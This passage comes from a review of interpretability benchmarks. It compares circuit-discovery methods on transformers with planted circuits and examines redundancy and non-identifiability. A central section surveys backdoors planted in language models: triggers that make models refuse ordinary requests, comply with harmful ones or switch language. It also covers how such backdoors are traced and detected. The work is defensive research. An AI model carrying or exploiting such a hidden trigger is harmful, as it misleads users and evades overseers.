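No published study appears to have used IIT or SIIT to plant an OR gate or a backup. The closest work is *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026), which built a synthetic network with critical components, redundant pairs, replaceable components and synergistic pairs, all known by construction. A second model saw the results of some interventions on the network and had to predict the results of others. Weight size, gradients and single ablations were enough to identify the critical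 components. Tests on pairs added information about how components relate. Over 30 runs, raising the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 reduced the average prediction error on unseen interventions from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The method recovered redundancy well but did not reliably recover synergy. This is evidence that planted redundancy can serve as a test, although the network was not a transformer trained to follow a program, and the experiment did not compare circuit-discovery algorithms.

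### Several circuits in one model

An InterpBench model has one task, so a component has at most one job. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained models in which two or more known circuits run through the same MLPs. They wrote programs for four tasks:

- deciding whether a string of brackets is balanced;
- deciding whether it has more opening than closing brackets;
- removing tokens that repeat the one before;
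- removing tokens that have appeared anywhere earlier.

They first trained each circuit on its own to check that a transformer could implement it. Then they combined programs into one target, started every input with a token that identifies the task, and reserved an attention head to read that token. The circuits shared MLPs but not heads.

Swaps between tasks caused an unexpected problem. If the task token comes from one input and the text from another, the program for brackets may receive the letter "c", for which it has no rule. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with random ones from the right vocabulary.

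They hoped that the shared MLPs would contain neurons that respond to unrelated things, as neurons in language models often do, but had no time to check. Mueller suggested that components with different jobs look redundant on narrow prompts. Models of this kind could test that, because the experimenter would know both jobs and could test the model on one task or both.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also pointed out that if an interpretability tool fails to find the planted mechanism in any model trained this way, the tool may be at fault, or the training may not have produced the intended mechanism. They judged that some of the public InterpBench models didn't work as intended and that others had memorised their answers. They considered five of the cases the most robust, including the one that computes shares of "x".

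### Learning from the answer keys

An algorithm can learn to identify circuits if it has enough known examples. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* treats each transformer as a graph and trains a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph, to predict which edges belong to the circuit. The trained network can score the edges of models it was not trained on.

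InterpBench contains few different circuits, as the study found when assembling its data. The study started from the 84 Tracr-based models then in use and added 8 of its own. It dropped 48 InterpBench models because each had the same circuit as one of 8 models it kept. It dropped another because the released model was defective, and two more because they were too closely related to test cases. That left 25 cases for training and 16 for testing, 15 of which came from InterpBench.

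On the 16 test cases, the graph network reached a median AUC of 0.946. Without the exchange of information between edges, it reached 0.926. PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph networks that the study adapted to transformers, reached 0.950, and EAP-IG did best of all. These scores use circuits of ten fixed sizes. When the study used every possible cut-off instead, the order changed, as the first column of this table shows:

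| Method | Median AUC, all cut-offs | Median precision, circuit no larger than the key | Median recall, same circuits | Mean area under the faithfulness curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.956 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.945 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.831 |
| Graph network | 0.945 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.820 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.894 |
| Subnetwork probing, edge-wise | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.952 |
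| Subnetwork probing, node-wise | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.861 |

(For the first column, cross-validation selected a different version of the graph network than for the others.)

EAP came last in the evaluation by Gupta and colleagues, but here it is third, well ahead of both kinds of probing. The two evaluations share only some of their cases, and the rerun used validation data to choose how to turn each method's scores into circuits. The order of the methods below ACDC and EAP-IG therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up.

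The median answer key contains only 5.7% of a model's edges, so here too a method can have a good AUC and still return a poor circuit. When the methods had to return circuits no larger than the answer key, none had a median recall above 0.6.

Edge-wise probing is nearly the best method by faithfulness but one of the worst by agreement with the known circuit. The study notes that a circuit can preserve behaviour without containing the known edges. Training was meant to leave these models only one route to the answer, so faithfulness is probably an even weaker guide to the known circuit in models with several routes.

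The study also gives a mathematical reason for considering edges together. If two edges feed the same component, their interaction is the effect of corrupting both minus the sum of the effects of corrupting each. For small changes d₁ and d₂ in what the edges carry, the interaction is approximately

d₁ᵀ Q d₂,

where Q is the curvature of the performance measure at the component's clean input. This approximation requires a smooth function, and the hand-wired OR gate shows what happens without one. The interaction between its two heads is −1, but Q is zero at the clean input, so the formula predicts no interaction at all. Curvature at the clean input is no better than the gradient there at revealing a saturated OR gate.

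## What do planted backdoors show about finding a mechanism?

Transformers trained to follow a known program are small and perform only a few simple tasks. A backdoor lets researchers plant a known behaviour in a full-sized language model and tie it to a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

Researchers who plant a backdoor can write any number of prompt pairs that differ only in the trigger, which are ideal for patching. But gradient descent determines which components recognise the trigger, carry the signal and produce the response. An ordinary backdoor therefore gives researchers a known input and output to check a method's findings against, but not a known mechanism.

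For some tests, knowing the trigger is enough. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses triggers to test methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output, so the correct answer is the trigger itself. Testing circuit discovery requires knowing which components produce the backdoor behavior, and researchers who have looked for them have reached different answers. An early attempt, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), found that MLPs mattered most. Several later studies have concentrated on attention heads.

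### Which heads carry a fine-tuned backdoor?

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of backdoor in two 7-billion-parameter chat models. One made the model label world news as sport, another made it refuse ordinary requests, and the third made it comply with harmful ones. To rank the attention heads, they averaged each head's output over triggered prompts and inserted that average into runs without the trigger, one head at a time. This is a form of denoising, with the triggered run as the clean run. They report that ablating about 3% of the heads then lowered the attack success rate (the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted response) by over 90%.

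Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, point out that this was the best case. The effect was inconsistent and did not carry over between types of backdoor. Yu and colleagues also didn't measure the damage to the rest of the model, so an attack success rate of zero could mean that the model can no longer write sentences. If the success rate counts only one exact refusal, a model that refuses in other words would also pass as repaired.

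Redundancy could explain why some of the ablations failed. Denoising detects every input of an OR gate, so removing only the few highest-ranked heads may leave another head that can still produce the response. But the ablations would also fail if the backdoor ran mainly through MLPs, which the ranking leaves out.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports large effects from single heads. In the layers most important to the backdoor, forcing one head to attend evenly to all earlier tokens lowered the attack success rate by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. These backdoors may be more concentrated, or one of the two methods may be better at finding the right heads. We can't tell without knowing which components carry each backdoor.

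### Triggers planted during pretraining

The Gaperon models, a family of English–French language models, contain two harmless backdoors that their developers planted during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes a model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the heads involved in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They patched head outputs from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with a fake Latin phrase of the same length. In a separate experiment, they patched head outputs from French or German texts into English ones. They compared the ten most important heads from each experiment. The overlap (heads in both lists divided by heads in either) was between 0.18 and 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. The overlap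 expected by chance is less than 0.01.

The trigger seems to work partly by activating heads that the model already uses to choose its output language. Those heads are part of the backdoor's mechanism, but an answer key that listed only what the poisoned data added would omit them.

Ablating the shared heads made the models much worse at predicting German continuations, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models default to French because they were trained on so much of it. Spare French heads would produce the same result, and the experiment does not distinguish the two explanations.

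Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, numbered from 0. They found three stages:

1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens at the last position of the prompt. No head restores more than about 3% of the effect when patched alone, and the top ten together account for 20–25%.
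2. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers, where no MLP adds to it.
3. The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words. Patching it alone restores about 62% of the effect.

Replacing the activations at the last position in any one of the layers removed nearly all of the preference for French. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that no redundant route runs through other positions. Components could still be redundant, since several heads could write the same information to the same position. The small effects of single heads don't resolve this, because denoising one head has little effect whether the heads contribute small independent amounts or need one another, as the inputs of an AND gate do.

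The choice of corruption also affected the results. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger with random noise, but 47% when they replaced it with common English words. The noise had apparently disrupted the other positions so badly that later heads could not finish combining the trigger. From layer 7 onwards, the results for the two corruptions differed by no more than about three percentage points.

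### Detecting a trigger without finding its mechanism

Many tools can detect a trigger, but detection is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it may appear. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested this on Gaperon with sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation using a few features from a large dictionary. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text, then tried to control the model with them.

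At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the attention output identified triggered prompts perfectly. But amplifying features from the attention-output autoencoder produced French on at most 1% of prompts without the trigger, and removing them did not suppress the switch to French. In the residual stream, amplifying one feature produced French on 89% of untriggered prompts, and removing a selected group of features lowered the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

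The circuit that Kulumba and colleagues traced suggests why. The residual stream already carries the signal by layer 15, so the output of any one later attention layer may reflect the trigger without being needed for the response.

Antoun and colleagues had trained these autoencoders on text with extra triggered examples. For the German trigger, removing residual features lowered the rate of German by up to 92 percentage points, but amplifying single features almost never produced German. They suggest that one feature may not be enough because the models had seen little German in training. Yet when they trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, one residual feature at the same layer produced German on 93% of untriggered prompts. So a single feature can be enough to make a model write German if the autoencoder has learned the right one.

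TrojAI, a larger programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested the detection of backdoors, which it called "trojans", across many models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes linear probes trained on 40 language models with known triggers. Each probe classified new inputs using the direction between the average activation on inputs where the trojan was active and the average on inputs where it wasn't. At the best layer for each trojan, the mean ROC-AUC was 0.935 and the median 0.993. Performance usually levelled off after layer 4 of 32.

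Such a result can easily mislead. The probes at first did well even on the input embeddings, before the model had computed anything, probably because they detected the trigger's last word. When the researchers added that word to the clean prompts as a control, the probes scored at chance there and improved over the first few layers. Scores also depended on how the trojan had been trained. The average best score was 0.998 when the planted response had always come directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

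Both TrojAI and the Gaperon studies therefore place trigger recognition in roughly the first quarter of the model. A probe can show the layer at which information becomes available, but not which components produced it or whether the model uses it. It also detects only what its labels describe. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English. In layers 17 to 26, these probes classified triggered prompts as English, even though the signal for French was present and the output depended on it.

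Reese and colleagues had less success with sparse autoencoders. They compared a poisoned question-answering model with a clean one and looked for features that responded to the trigger. The trigger seemed to change which features were active in some layers, but a harmless control word did the same, so they could not identify a trojan feature.

### Fixing the location in advance

Masiak and colleagues planted a backdoor in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model, and restricted the backdoor's location. The most common kind of adapter, LoRA, adds an update BA to a weight matrix. A turns the input x into r numbers, called latents, and B turns the latents back into a vector.

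The latents of an ordinary LoRA are hard to interpret one by one, because

(BM⁻¹)(MA) = BA

for any invertible matrix M. The latents can be mixed together in endless ways without any change in the output. TopKLoRA removes nearly all of this freedom by keeping only the k largest latents for each token:

update = (α/r) · B · TopK(ReLU(Ax)),

where α sets the strength. Each latent then has its own condition for becoming active (a row of A) and its own effect (a column of B).

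For the main test, Masiak and colleagues attached an adapter to each of 63 weight matrices in nine layers of Gemma-2-2b. Each adapter had 64 latents, for a total of 4,032, and at most eight latents per adapter could be active on a token. The training data combined 10,000 ordinary instructions with 500 that contained a trigger tag and were paired with a fixed hostile response.

Gradient routing, which determines which weights learn from which examples, controlled the backdoor's location. Triggered examples updated only the first d latents of each adapter, while ordinary examples updated all 64. Together, the first d latents of every adapter form the planted set, which has 504 latents for d = 8 and 63 for d = 1. Setting the planted set to zero removed the response on all 4,000 held-out triggered prompts for every value of d tested.

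This check shows that the other latents cannot produce the response by themselves, though they may still help the planted ones. Not every planted latent has to take part, either. The planted set bounds the mechanism without listing its parts, so Masiak and colleagues measured what share of the circuit they found lay inside the set. This share is a kind of precision, but recall has no clear meaning here because a correct circuit may leave out some planted latents.

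A circuit had to pass two tests, which are strict versions of completeness and faithfulness:

- Necessity: with the circuit's latents set to zero, the model gives the planted response on none of the test prompts.
- Sufficiency: with all the adapter's other latents set to zero, the attack success rate stays within two standard errors of the intact model's.

The search first scores each latent with integrated gradients, comparing the same prompt with and without the trigger. It then goes through the latents from the weakest score to the strongest and discards each one if the remaining circuit still passes both tests. Finally, it ranks the surviving latents ahead of the discarded ones and tests the top 50, 100, 150 and so on with new prompts until a group passes.

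The middle step resembles ACDC, but ACDC checks only that the remaining circuit preserves the output, so it drops one input of an OR gate. Here the necessity test prevents that, because an input left outside the circuit would still produce the response after the circuit was removed.

The tests prevent one kind of dormant backup from activating. Setting an active latent to zero in these tests doesn't let the next-largest latent in that adapter take its place among the eight, whereas deleting the active latent from the adapter could.

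The results were:

| Planted latents per adapter (d) | Planted latents in total | Median circuit size | Share of circuit in planted set, median (range) | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 504 | 50 | 98% (57–100%) | 12.5% |
| 4 | 252 | 50 | 80% (36–96%) | 6.2% |
| 2 | 126 | 100 | 39% (16–62%) | 3.1% |
| 1 | 63 | 75 | 42% (31–52%) | 1.6% |
| No routing | none | 200 | 11% (10–12%) | 12.5% |

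In the control without routing, the overlap between the search results and the first eight latents of each adapter is close to chance, so the search doesn't simply favour those latents. With routing, the overlap is far above chance at every width, although each row covers only three models (two for d = 1, where one model failed verification).

The lower shares for d = 2 and d = 1 partly reflect the circuit sizes the search tried. It never tested fewer than 50 latents, and the largest circuit it found for d = 2 had 300. Even with a perfect ranking, only 126 of those 300 (42%) could have been in the planted set.

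This is good evidence that the search can find a planted mechanism in a sparse adapter, but weaker evidence about ordinary weights, because sparsity itself concentrated the backdoor. Without routing, the median circuit in the same nine layers of Gemma took up 7.4% of a TopKLoRA adapter and 69.4% of an ordinary LoRA. Zeroing a random group of latents as large as the circuit also removed the backdoor from the ordinary LoRA, but not from TopKLoRA. Masiak and colleagues ranked only the adapter's latents and did not trace the frozen model's contribution, which the Gaperon results suggest could be substantial.

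### Why the whole planted set can fail

Keeping only the planted set reproduced the backdoor in just 2 of the 11 models, yet in all 11 a circuit drawn entirely from that set passed both tests. When Masiak and colleagues added planted latents in order of rank, the success rate came close to 1 within the first 10 to 30, then fell as they added more.

They attribute this to some planted latents suppressing the response once the rest of the adapter is off. This is plausible because the planted latents also learned from the 10,000 ordinary examples, so some may favour ordinary answers. To see how this can happen, suppose a small model has three latents. Planted latent a adds 3 to a score, planted latent s subtracts 2, and ordinary latent c adds 2. The model gives the planted response if the score is at least 3.

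| Latents kept | Score | Planted response? |
|---|---|---|
| a, s and c (intact model) | 3 | yes |
| c (planted set removed) | 2 | no |
| a and s (planted set alone) | 1 | no |
| a | 3 | yes |
| s and c (a removed) | 0 | no |

The planted set is necessary but not sufficient, while *a* alone is both. A set is necessary if the other latents can't produce the response without it, and sufficient if it can produce the response on its own. Adding latents to a sufficient circuit can make it fail only if some latent suppresses the response.

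Masiak and colleagues take the result as a sign of high redundancy, with several equivalent circuits. The failure of the whole set doesn't show this by itself, since *a* has no duplicate in the small model. Their better evidence comes from adapters on a single layer, where they repeated the search with the latents in different random orders. The surviving sets overlapped by only 7–23%, around a shared core of 3 to 9 latents, yet every resulting circuit passed both tests.

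A majority vote among three latents has three equally correct circuits, because any two of the latents pass both tests. An OR gate cannot produce this pattern, because a circuit must include both of the gate's inputs to pass the necessity test.

### Is a planted trigger too easy?

The main objection to all these tests is that a fine-tuned trigger may be much simpler than a behaviour a model learns during ordinary training. In the TopKLoRA models, both the trigger and the response are fixed strings. A search that finds this mechanism might fail on a task like IOI, where the model has to work out the answer from the sentence.

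*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports the objection. It compared models before and after fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, in 33 cases using models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Even on unrelated text, the activations differed clearly enough for an AI agent to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. The paper calls these signals artificially strong compared with those of realistic training, and recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Masiak and colleagues did mix in 20 ordinary examples for every triggered one, but that does not make the trigger any more complex.

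TrojAI also studied "natural trojans", exploitable shortcuts that models learn from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Reese and colleagues consider these generally harder to detect than planted ones, which suggests that success with planted triggers may overstate how well a method would do on learned behaviour.

The Gaperon triggers are the best evidence on the other side. The model learned them during pretraining, they reuse heads that serve ordinary language, and no single early head accounts for much of the effect. A fixed phrase can evidently have a mechanism spread over many components. However, Kulumba and colleagues warn that backdoors added by fine-tuning may work differently, so their findings don't show that fine-tuned triggers are realistic in general.

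Interpretability methods have also failed on planted triggers. Ablating selected heads worked inconsistently, TrojAI's sparse autoencoders did not isolate a trojan feature, and perfect detectors in Gaperon often did not control the output. These failures are more telling because the planted behaviour is simple, though its simplicity also makes success less informative. Masiak and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed tag limits the complexity of what the model learned, and that their search requires knowing the trigger. They plan to try triggers defined by meaning, and searches that are not given the trigger.

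## What happens when a synthetic task has several solutions?

A backdoor's trigger may be too simple to produce a realistic mechanism. Experimenters can also encourage redundancy by designing a task that a network can solve in two ways. They train a network on the task and then check what it has learned.

### Two cues for one answer

In a two-cue task, every training example contains two cues, and each is enough to determine the right answer. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes a version in which each image has an object and a texture, and the texture matches the object with probability p during training. If p is 1, either cue determines the answer.

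In some test images, the object and texture still indicate the same class. In others they indicate different classes, and in the rest one cue is weakened or missing. For the conflicting images, the experimenter counts how often the model's answer matches the object and how often it matches the texture.

A network trained on data with two sufficient cues may use only one of them. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports an experiment in which networks were trained on images where a symbol and a low-level pattern each gave the answer. The networks were then tested on new images in which the pattern was wrong 23% of the time. They scored about 76%, close to the 77% of images in which the pattern was correct, so they had learned only the pattern.

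When the pattern was also wrong in 23% of the training images, accuracy on the same kind of test rose to 80–87%. A network that followed only the pattern could not exceed 77%, so these networks must have used the symbol too. But this remedy changes the task, because the pattern no longer determines the answer.

### Why one solution can crowd out another

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how this can happen in a transformer. The models read pairs of tokens and have to complete the last pair. If "a b" appeared earlier and the text ends with "a", the answer is "b".

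A model can look up the earlier pair and copy from it, or it can memorise during training that "a" usually goes with "b". Memory fails on rare tokens, which the model never sees often enough to memorise, and on common tokens that appear with an unusual partner. Let r be the share of queries about rare tokens, and v the share of common-token queries with an unusual partner. Once the model has memorised the usual pairs, the gradient that trains the lookup route shrinks to about

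r + (1 − r)v

of its former size. If r and v are both 0.1, the factor is 0.19. If both are 0, memory answers every query and almost no error is left to train the lookup route. A task with two perfect cues is in the same position once the network has learned one of them well. The proof covers a simplified transformer without MLPs, so it can only suggest why the image networks ignored the symbol.

The starting weights can also determine which solution wins. Lookup needs two attention heads in different layers, so a three-layer model with one head per layer has three possible pairs. Musat and colleagues trained several thousand such models from different starting points. They defined the winner as the pair with the lowest loss when the other units were removed. A model may therefore also contain parts of a second pair, but training did not necessarily build all three.

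The formula also suggests that a model can be made to learn both routes by including enough queries that only one of them can answer. Musat and colleagues did this in two-layer models, where memory appeared first and lookup later. Ablations confirmed that each route produced its own ability without the other. Both routes should give the right answer when a common token appears with its usual partner, so those prompts would make a good test of redundancy. Musat and colleagues studied how the routes form, but did not test whether circuit discovery finds both.

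### Checking what the network learned

Even a network that uses both cues may not be redundant. Suppose the cues c₁ and c₂ are always equal, either +1 or −1, and the sign of the output y is the answer. Three different networks fit the training data perfectly. The table gives their outputs when both cues are +1, when one or both are set to 0, and when the cues conflict:

| Network | Both cues | Without c₁ | Without c₂ | Without both | c₁ = 1, c₂ = −1 |
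|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = c₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y = (c₁ + c₂)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| y = c₁ + c₂, capped at ±1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the capped network is an OR gate. The averaging network adds two half-sized contributions, and a linear model can easily end up this way. If y = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ and both weights start at 0, they always receive the same gradient, so under a squared-error loss they both grow to 0.5. The size of the output distinguishes averaging from capping, but accuracy alone doesn't, because the 0.5 that remains when one contribution is removed still has the right sign.

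Removing a cue from the input doesn't show whether the network's components are redundant. The capped network might combine its cues in the first MLP and send the result through a single head, in which case it would still work if it lost either cue but fail if it lost that head. To verify redundancy between components, the experimenter has to ablate each route alone, which should leave the behaviour intact, and then both together, which should destroy it.

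*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows how training can depart from the plan even when a task requires two routes. It describes ten small transformers trained on prompts whose first token selects one of two rules. One rule is to copy the token that followed the query earlier in the prompt, and the other is to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

Seven of the ten models learned both rules with at least 99% accuracy. The researchers then ablated all the attention heads in the last three of the four layers, which should break copying but not the table, and, separately, all the MLPs in those layers, which should break the table but not copying. Six of the seven models passed this check. These models have no planned redundancy, since the two rules give different answers. The check is even more important for models meant to have duplicate routes, because a network can solve its task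 without building the second route.

The check has to be repeated for every trained model, because an answer key for one seed may be wrong for another. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained two-layer transformers on bracket sequences from different random seeds. Component effects predicted from one model correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects measured in the others, even after McCann aligned their weights.

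Dropout is another possible way to induce backups. If training switches off each route independently 10% of the time, adding a second route cuts the chance of losing every route from 10% to 1%. The Hydra effect shows that compensation can arise without dropout, but Wang and colleagues left open whether dropout caused GPT-2 small's backup heads. One could test this directly by training the same small transformer with and without dropping whole heads, then comparing single and joint ablations. No published study appears to have done this.

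### Redundancy inferred from joint ablation

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) looked for redundancy in transformers trained to sort or reverse lists of numbers. Each model had four layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 20 components. Ye trained the models on lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven, counting an answer as correct only if the whole list was right. Sorting had ten usable runs and reversal had nine, each with a different random seed.

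Ye ranked each model's components by the size of their weight gradients and by how much accuracy the model lost when each was ablated. The two rankings agreed fairly well on reversal (average correlation 0.72) but poorly on sorting (0.27, and −0.18 in the worst run). Ye called components that ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation "gradient bloats". In the sorting models, ablating one of them lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8.

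The joint loss should be compared with the sum of the individual losses. Ye instead compares it with the average loss from one component (43.8/3.1 ≈ 14), and so wrongly describes it as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict.

Ye doesn't state how many components were removed together. An appendix lists 35 such heads across the ten sorting runs, or 3.5 per run. If Ye ablated all of them, the individual losses add up to about 3.5 × 3.1 ≈ 11 points, and the actual loss was four times as large. If Ye removed only two per run, the actual loss was about seven times the sum of the individual losses.

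The runs also differed widely:

| Seed | Accuracy before ablation | Average loss, one component | Loss, joint ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 78% | 9.0 | 14 |
| 3030 | 72% | −1.3 | 10 |
| 1010 | 66% | 2.5 | 61 |
| 4040 | 73% | −0.5 | 73 |

With seed 42, the loss from joint removal was less than twice the average loss from a single removal, so that run shows no sign of redundancy. With seed 4040, single removals had little effect on average, but joint removal left no remaining performance.

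A separate test supports the claim that single ablations can mislead. When Ye removed two gradient bloats from each sorting model, performance fell by 25.4 points on average. Removing two "hidden heroes", which have small gradients but large effects when ablated alone, lowered it by only 13.9 points on average. Both results varied widely between runs.

Still, a large joint effect on accuracy doesn't show that one head takes over for another. Suppose the model scores the right number 2 points above the next-highest one, and each of two heads contributes 1.5 points to that lead. Removing one head leaves a lead of 0.5, so the answer is still right. Removing both leaves a lead of −1, so the answer is wrong. Accuracy falls only in the joint ablation, even though the contributions are additive and neither head responds to the loss of the other. Measuring the lead itself would distinguish this case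 from compensation.

The large gradients also fit poorly with a saturated OR gate, where the gradient is zero. Ye offers redundancy as a hypothesis about how these components form. Ye inferred the redundancy from the ablations rather than planting it, so there is no independent ground truth to check it against in these models.

Musat and colleagues report a weaker case in five-layer transformers that have to follow two links. From "a b" and "b c", the model should conclude that "a" leads to "c". They split each model's weights into elementary operations, such as attending to the previous position, and repeatedly removed the one that mattered least. The circuits that remained contained four standard operations and a few extra ones:

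| Model | Accuracy, trained model | Accuracy, circuit found | Accuracy, four standard operations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.938 | 0.922 (7 operations) | 0.594 |
| 2 | 0.906 | 0.844 (5 operations) | 0.719 |

Removing the extra operations from the first model lowers its accuracy by 33 percentage points, so the model relies on them, although Musat and colleagues describe them as part of a "slightly redundant ensemble". Evidence of redundancy would be that the extra operations could do the job of a missing standard one, but the paper reports no such test. The two models show that one task can lead to different circuits. The first has its standard operations in layers 1, 3 and 4 and the output, and the second has them in layers 1, 2 and 3 and the output.

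### Networks small enough to search completely

In a very small network, researchers can test every possible circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* credits Méloux and colleagues (2025) with the most systematic search of this kind, on small MLPs trained to compute logic functions. Several circuits in the same network reproduced its behaviour without error. A single circuit could be read as more than one algorithm, and more than one algorithm matched the network under interventions. This is called non-identifiability, which means that the evidence fits several explanations and gives no reason to choose one.

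The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network, and a simple count shows why it can. Take two hidden layers of w neurons each, and suppose that one neuron per layer is enough and any neuron in the first layer can feed any in the second. A set of neurons then works if it includes at least one from each layer. There are (2^w − 1)² such sets, and w² of them have no neuron to spare:

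| Neurons per layer | Sets that work | Smallest sets that work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 225 | 16 |

Counting different connections between the same neurons would add more.

Real networks are less uniform, but *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found the same trend in small networks trained on logic tasks. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness, although one might expect them to leave a single circuit.

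Stricter tests reduce the number of candidate circuits but may still leave several. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* is part of a series of posts about tiny networks trained on XOR, where several sets of neurons computed the function perfectly. Testing on noisy inputs and inputs far outside the training range did not settle which of the leading sets was best. Counterfactual tests seemed to favour one set, but all the ways of connecting its neurons that the post compared scored the same. Some of these versions did not contain one another, so removing superfluous connections would not reduce them all to the same circuit.

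A network can have many valid circuits and still depend on a single neuron. If a signal must pass through one particular neuron and then through any one of three others, there are three minimal circuits. The network is redundant only in its second step, because all three circuits share the first neuron and removing it destroys the behaviour.

### Different circuits that work alike

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt was a list of unrelated words: five words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again. The model had to produce the target. There were five conditions, four using words from different frequency bands in the training data and one using a mixed control set. The study ran ACDC on three sets of prompts per condition for each model, which gave 75 circuits.

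In the largest model, the average edge overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same condition and 0.366 between circuits from different conditions, so most of the variation appeared even when the kind of word stayed the same. In the smallest model, the overlaps were 0.795 and 0.763.

The circuits differed much less in what they could do. The study started with the edges that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one condition. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on prompts from their own condition and by 0.733 on prompts from the others, so edges that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words.

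The transformers trained on two rules served as a control. Their circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect a difference in mechanism, at least in small models built to have one.

One result counts against complete duplicate routes in the Pythia models. When the researchers removed a circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 0% in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest. If a second, fully separate route had existed outside the circuit, the model would still have copied correctly. The models could still contain spare parts that depend on a shared stage, as in the animacy search. The researchers therefore treat redundancy in the model itself as consistent with their results but not shown.

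How different the circuits seem also depends on whether they are compared by edges or by whole components. When the researchers kept only the edges shared by all conditions, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the five models. When they kept every outgoing edge of the components involved, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. Testing whole components can therefore make an incomplete set of edges look nearly sufficient.

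### What should a scorer accept?

Suppose a planted model has two interchangeable paths, A and B, with three edges each, and a method returns exactly A. The score depends on the answer key:

| Answer key | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All six edges of A and B | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either A or B | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 0 |

Which key is fair depends on what the circuit is for.

If the goal is to explain the intact model, there is a good case for accepting either path when both carry out the same steps. In that case, A describes the algorithm correctly, and including a second copy adds little. The case is weaker if the paths work differently. Someone who knew only about the lookup route in the models of Musat and colleagues would wrongly expect them to fail whenever the earlier pair was missing. When both paths are active, a key with all six edges also describes more accurately what the model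 is doing.

An answer key that lists only B is reasonable if A is dormant in the intact model. Otherwise, the score of 0 reflects only which path the key's author happened to find.

Accepting either path also requires a rule for mixtures. If each path has three edges, a method that returns two edges of A and one of B has a recall of 0.5 against the full key, the same as a method that returns all of A, even though it has found no working path. Its recall against the better-matching path is 2/3, and the circuit it returns fails a test of whether it works on its own.

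The rule should also exclude unnecessary components, but researchers can define "unnecessary" in several ways. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four notions of a minimal circuit, using a toy network that combines five components by XOR. Four of the components form two pairs whose members cancel each other out, so the fifth alone is enough to produce the output. Removing one member of a pair changes the output whenever that member is on, but removing both does not. A scorer that tests only single removals would keep all five components, while one that also tests pairs would keep only the fifth.

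Predicting ablations requires more than a list of edges. These are the predictions that a reader might make from different explanations of the same model:

| Explanation | Nothing cut | A cut | B cut | Both cut | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | works | fails | works | fails | 3 of 4 |
| All six edges are needed | works | fails | fails | fails | 2 of 4 |
| Either path is enough | works | works | works | fails | 4 of 4 |

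A method that returns all six edges gets full recall, but a reader who assumes every edge is necessary makes worse predictions than one who has seen only A. When the goal is prediction, the answer key has to state how the paths combine, and the score should measure how accurate the reader's predictions are.

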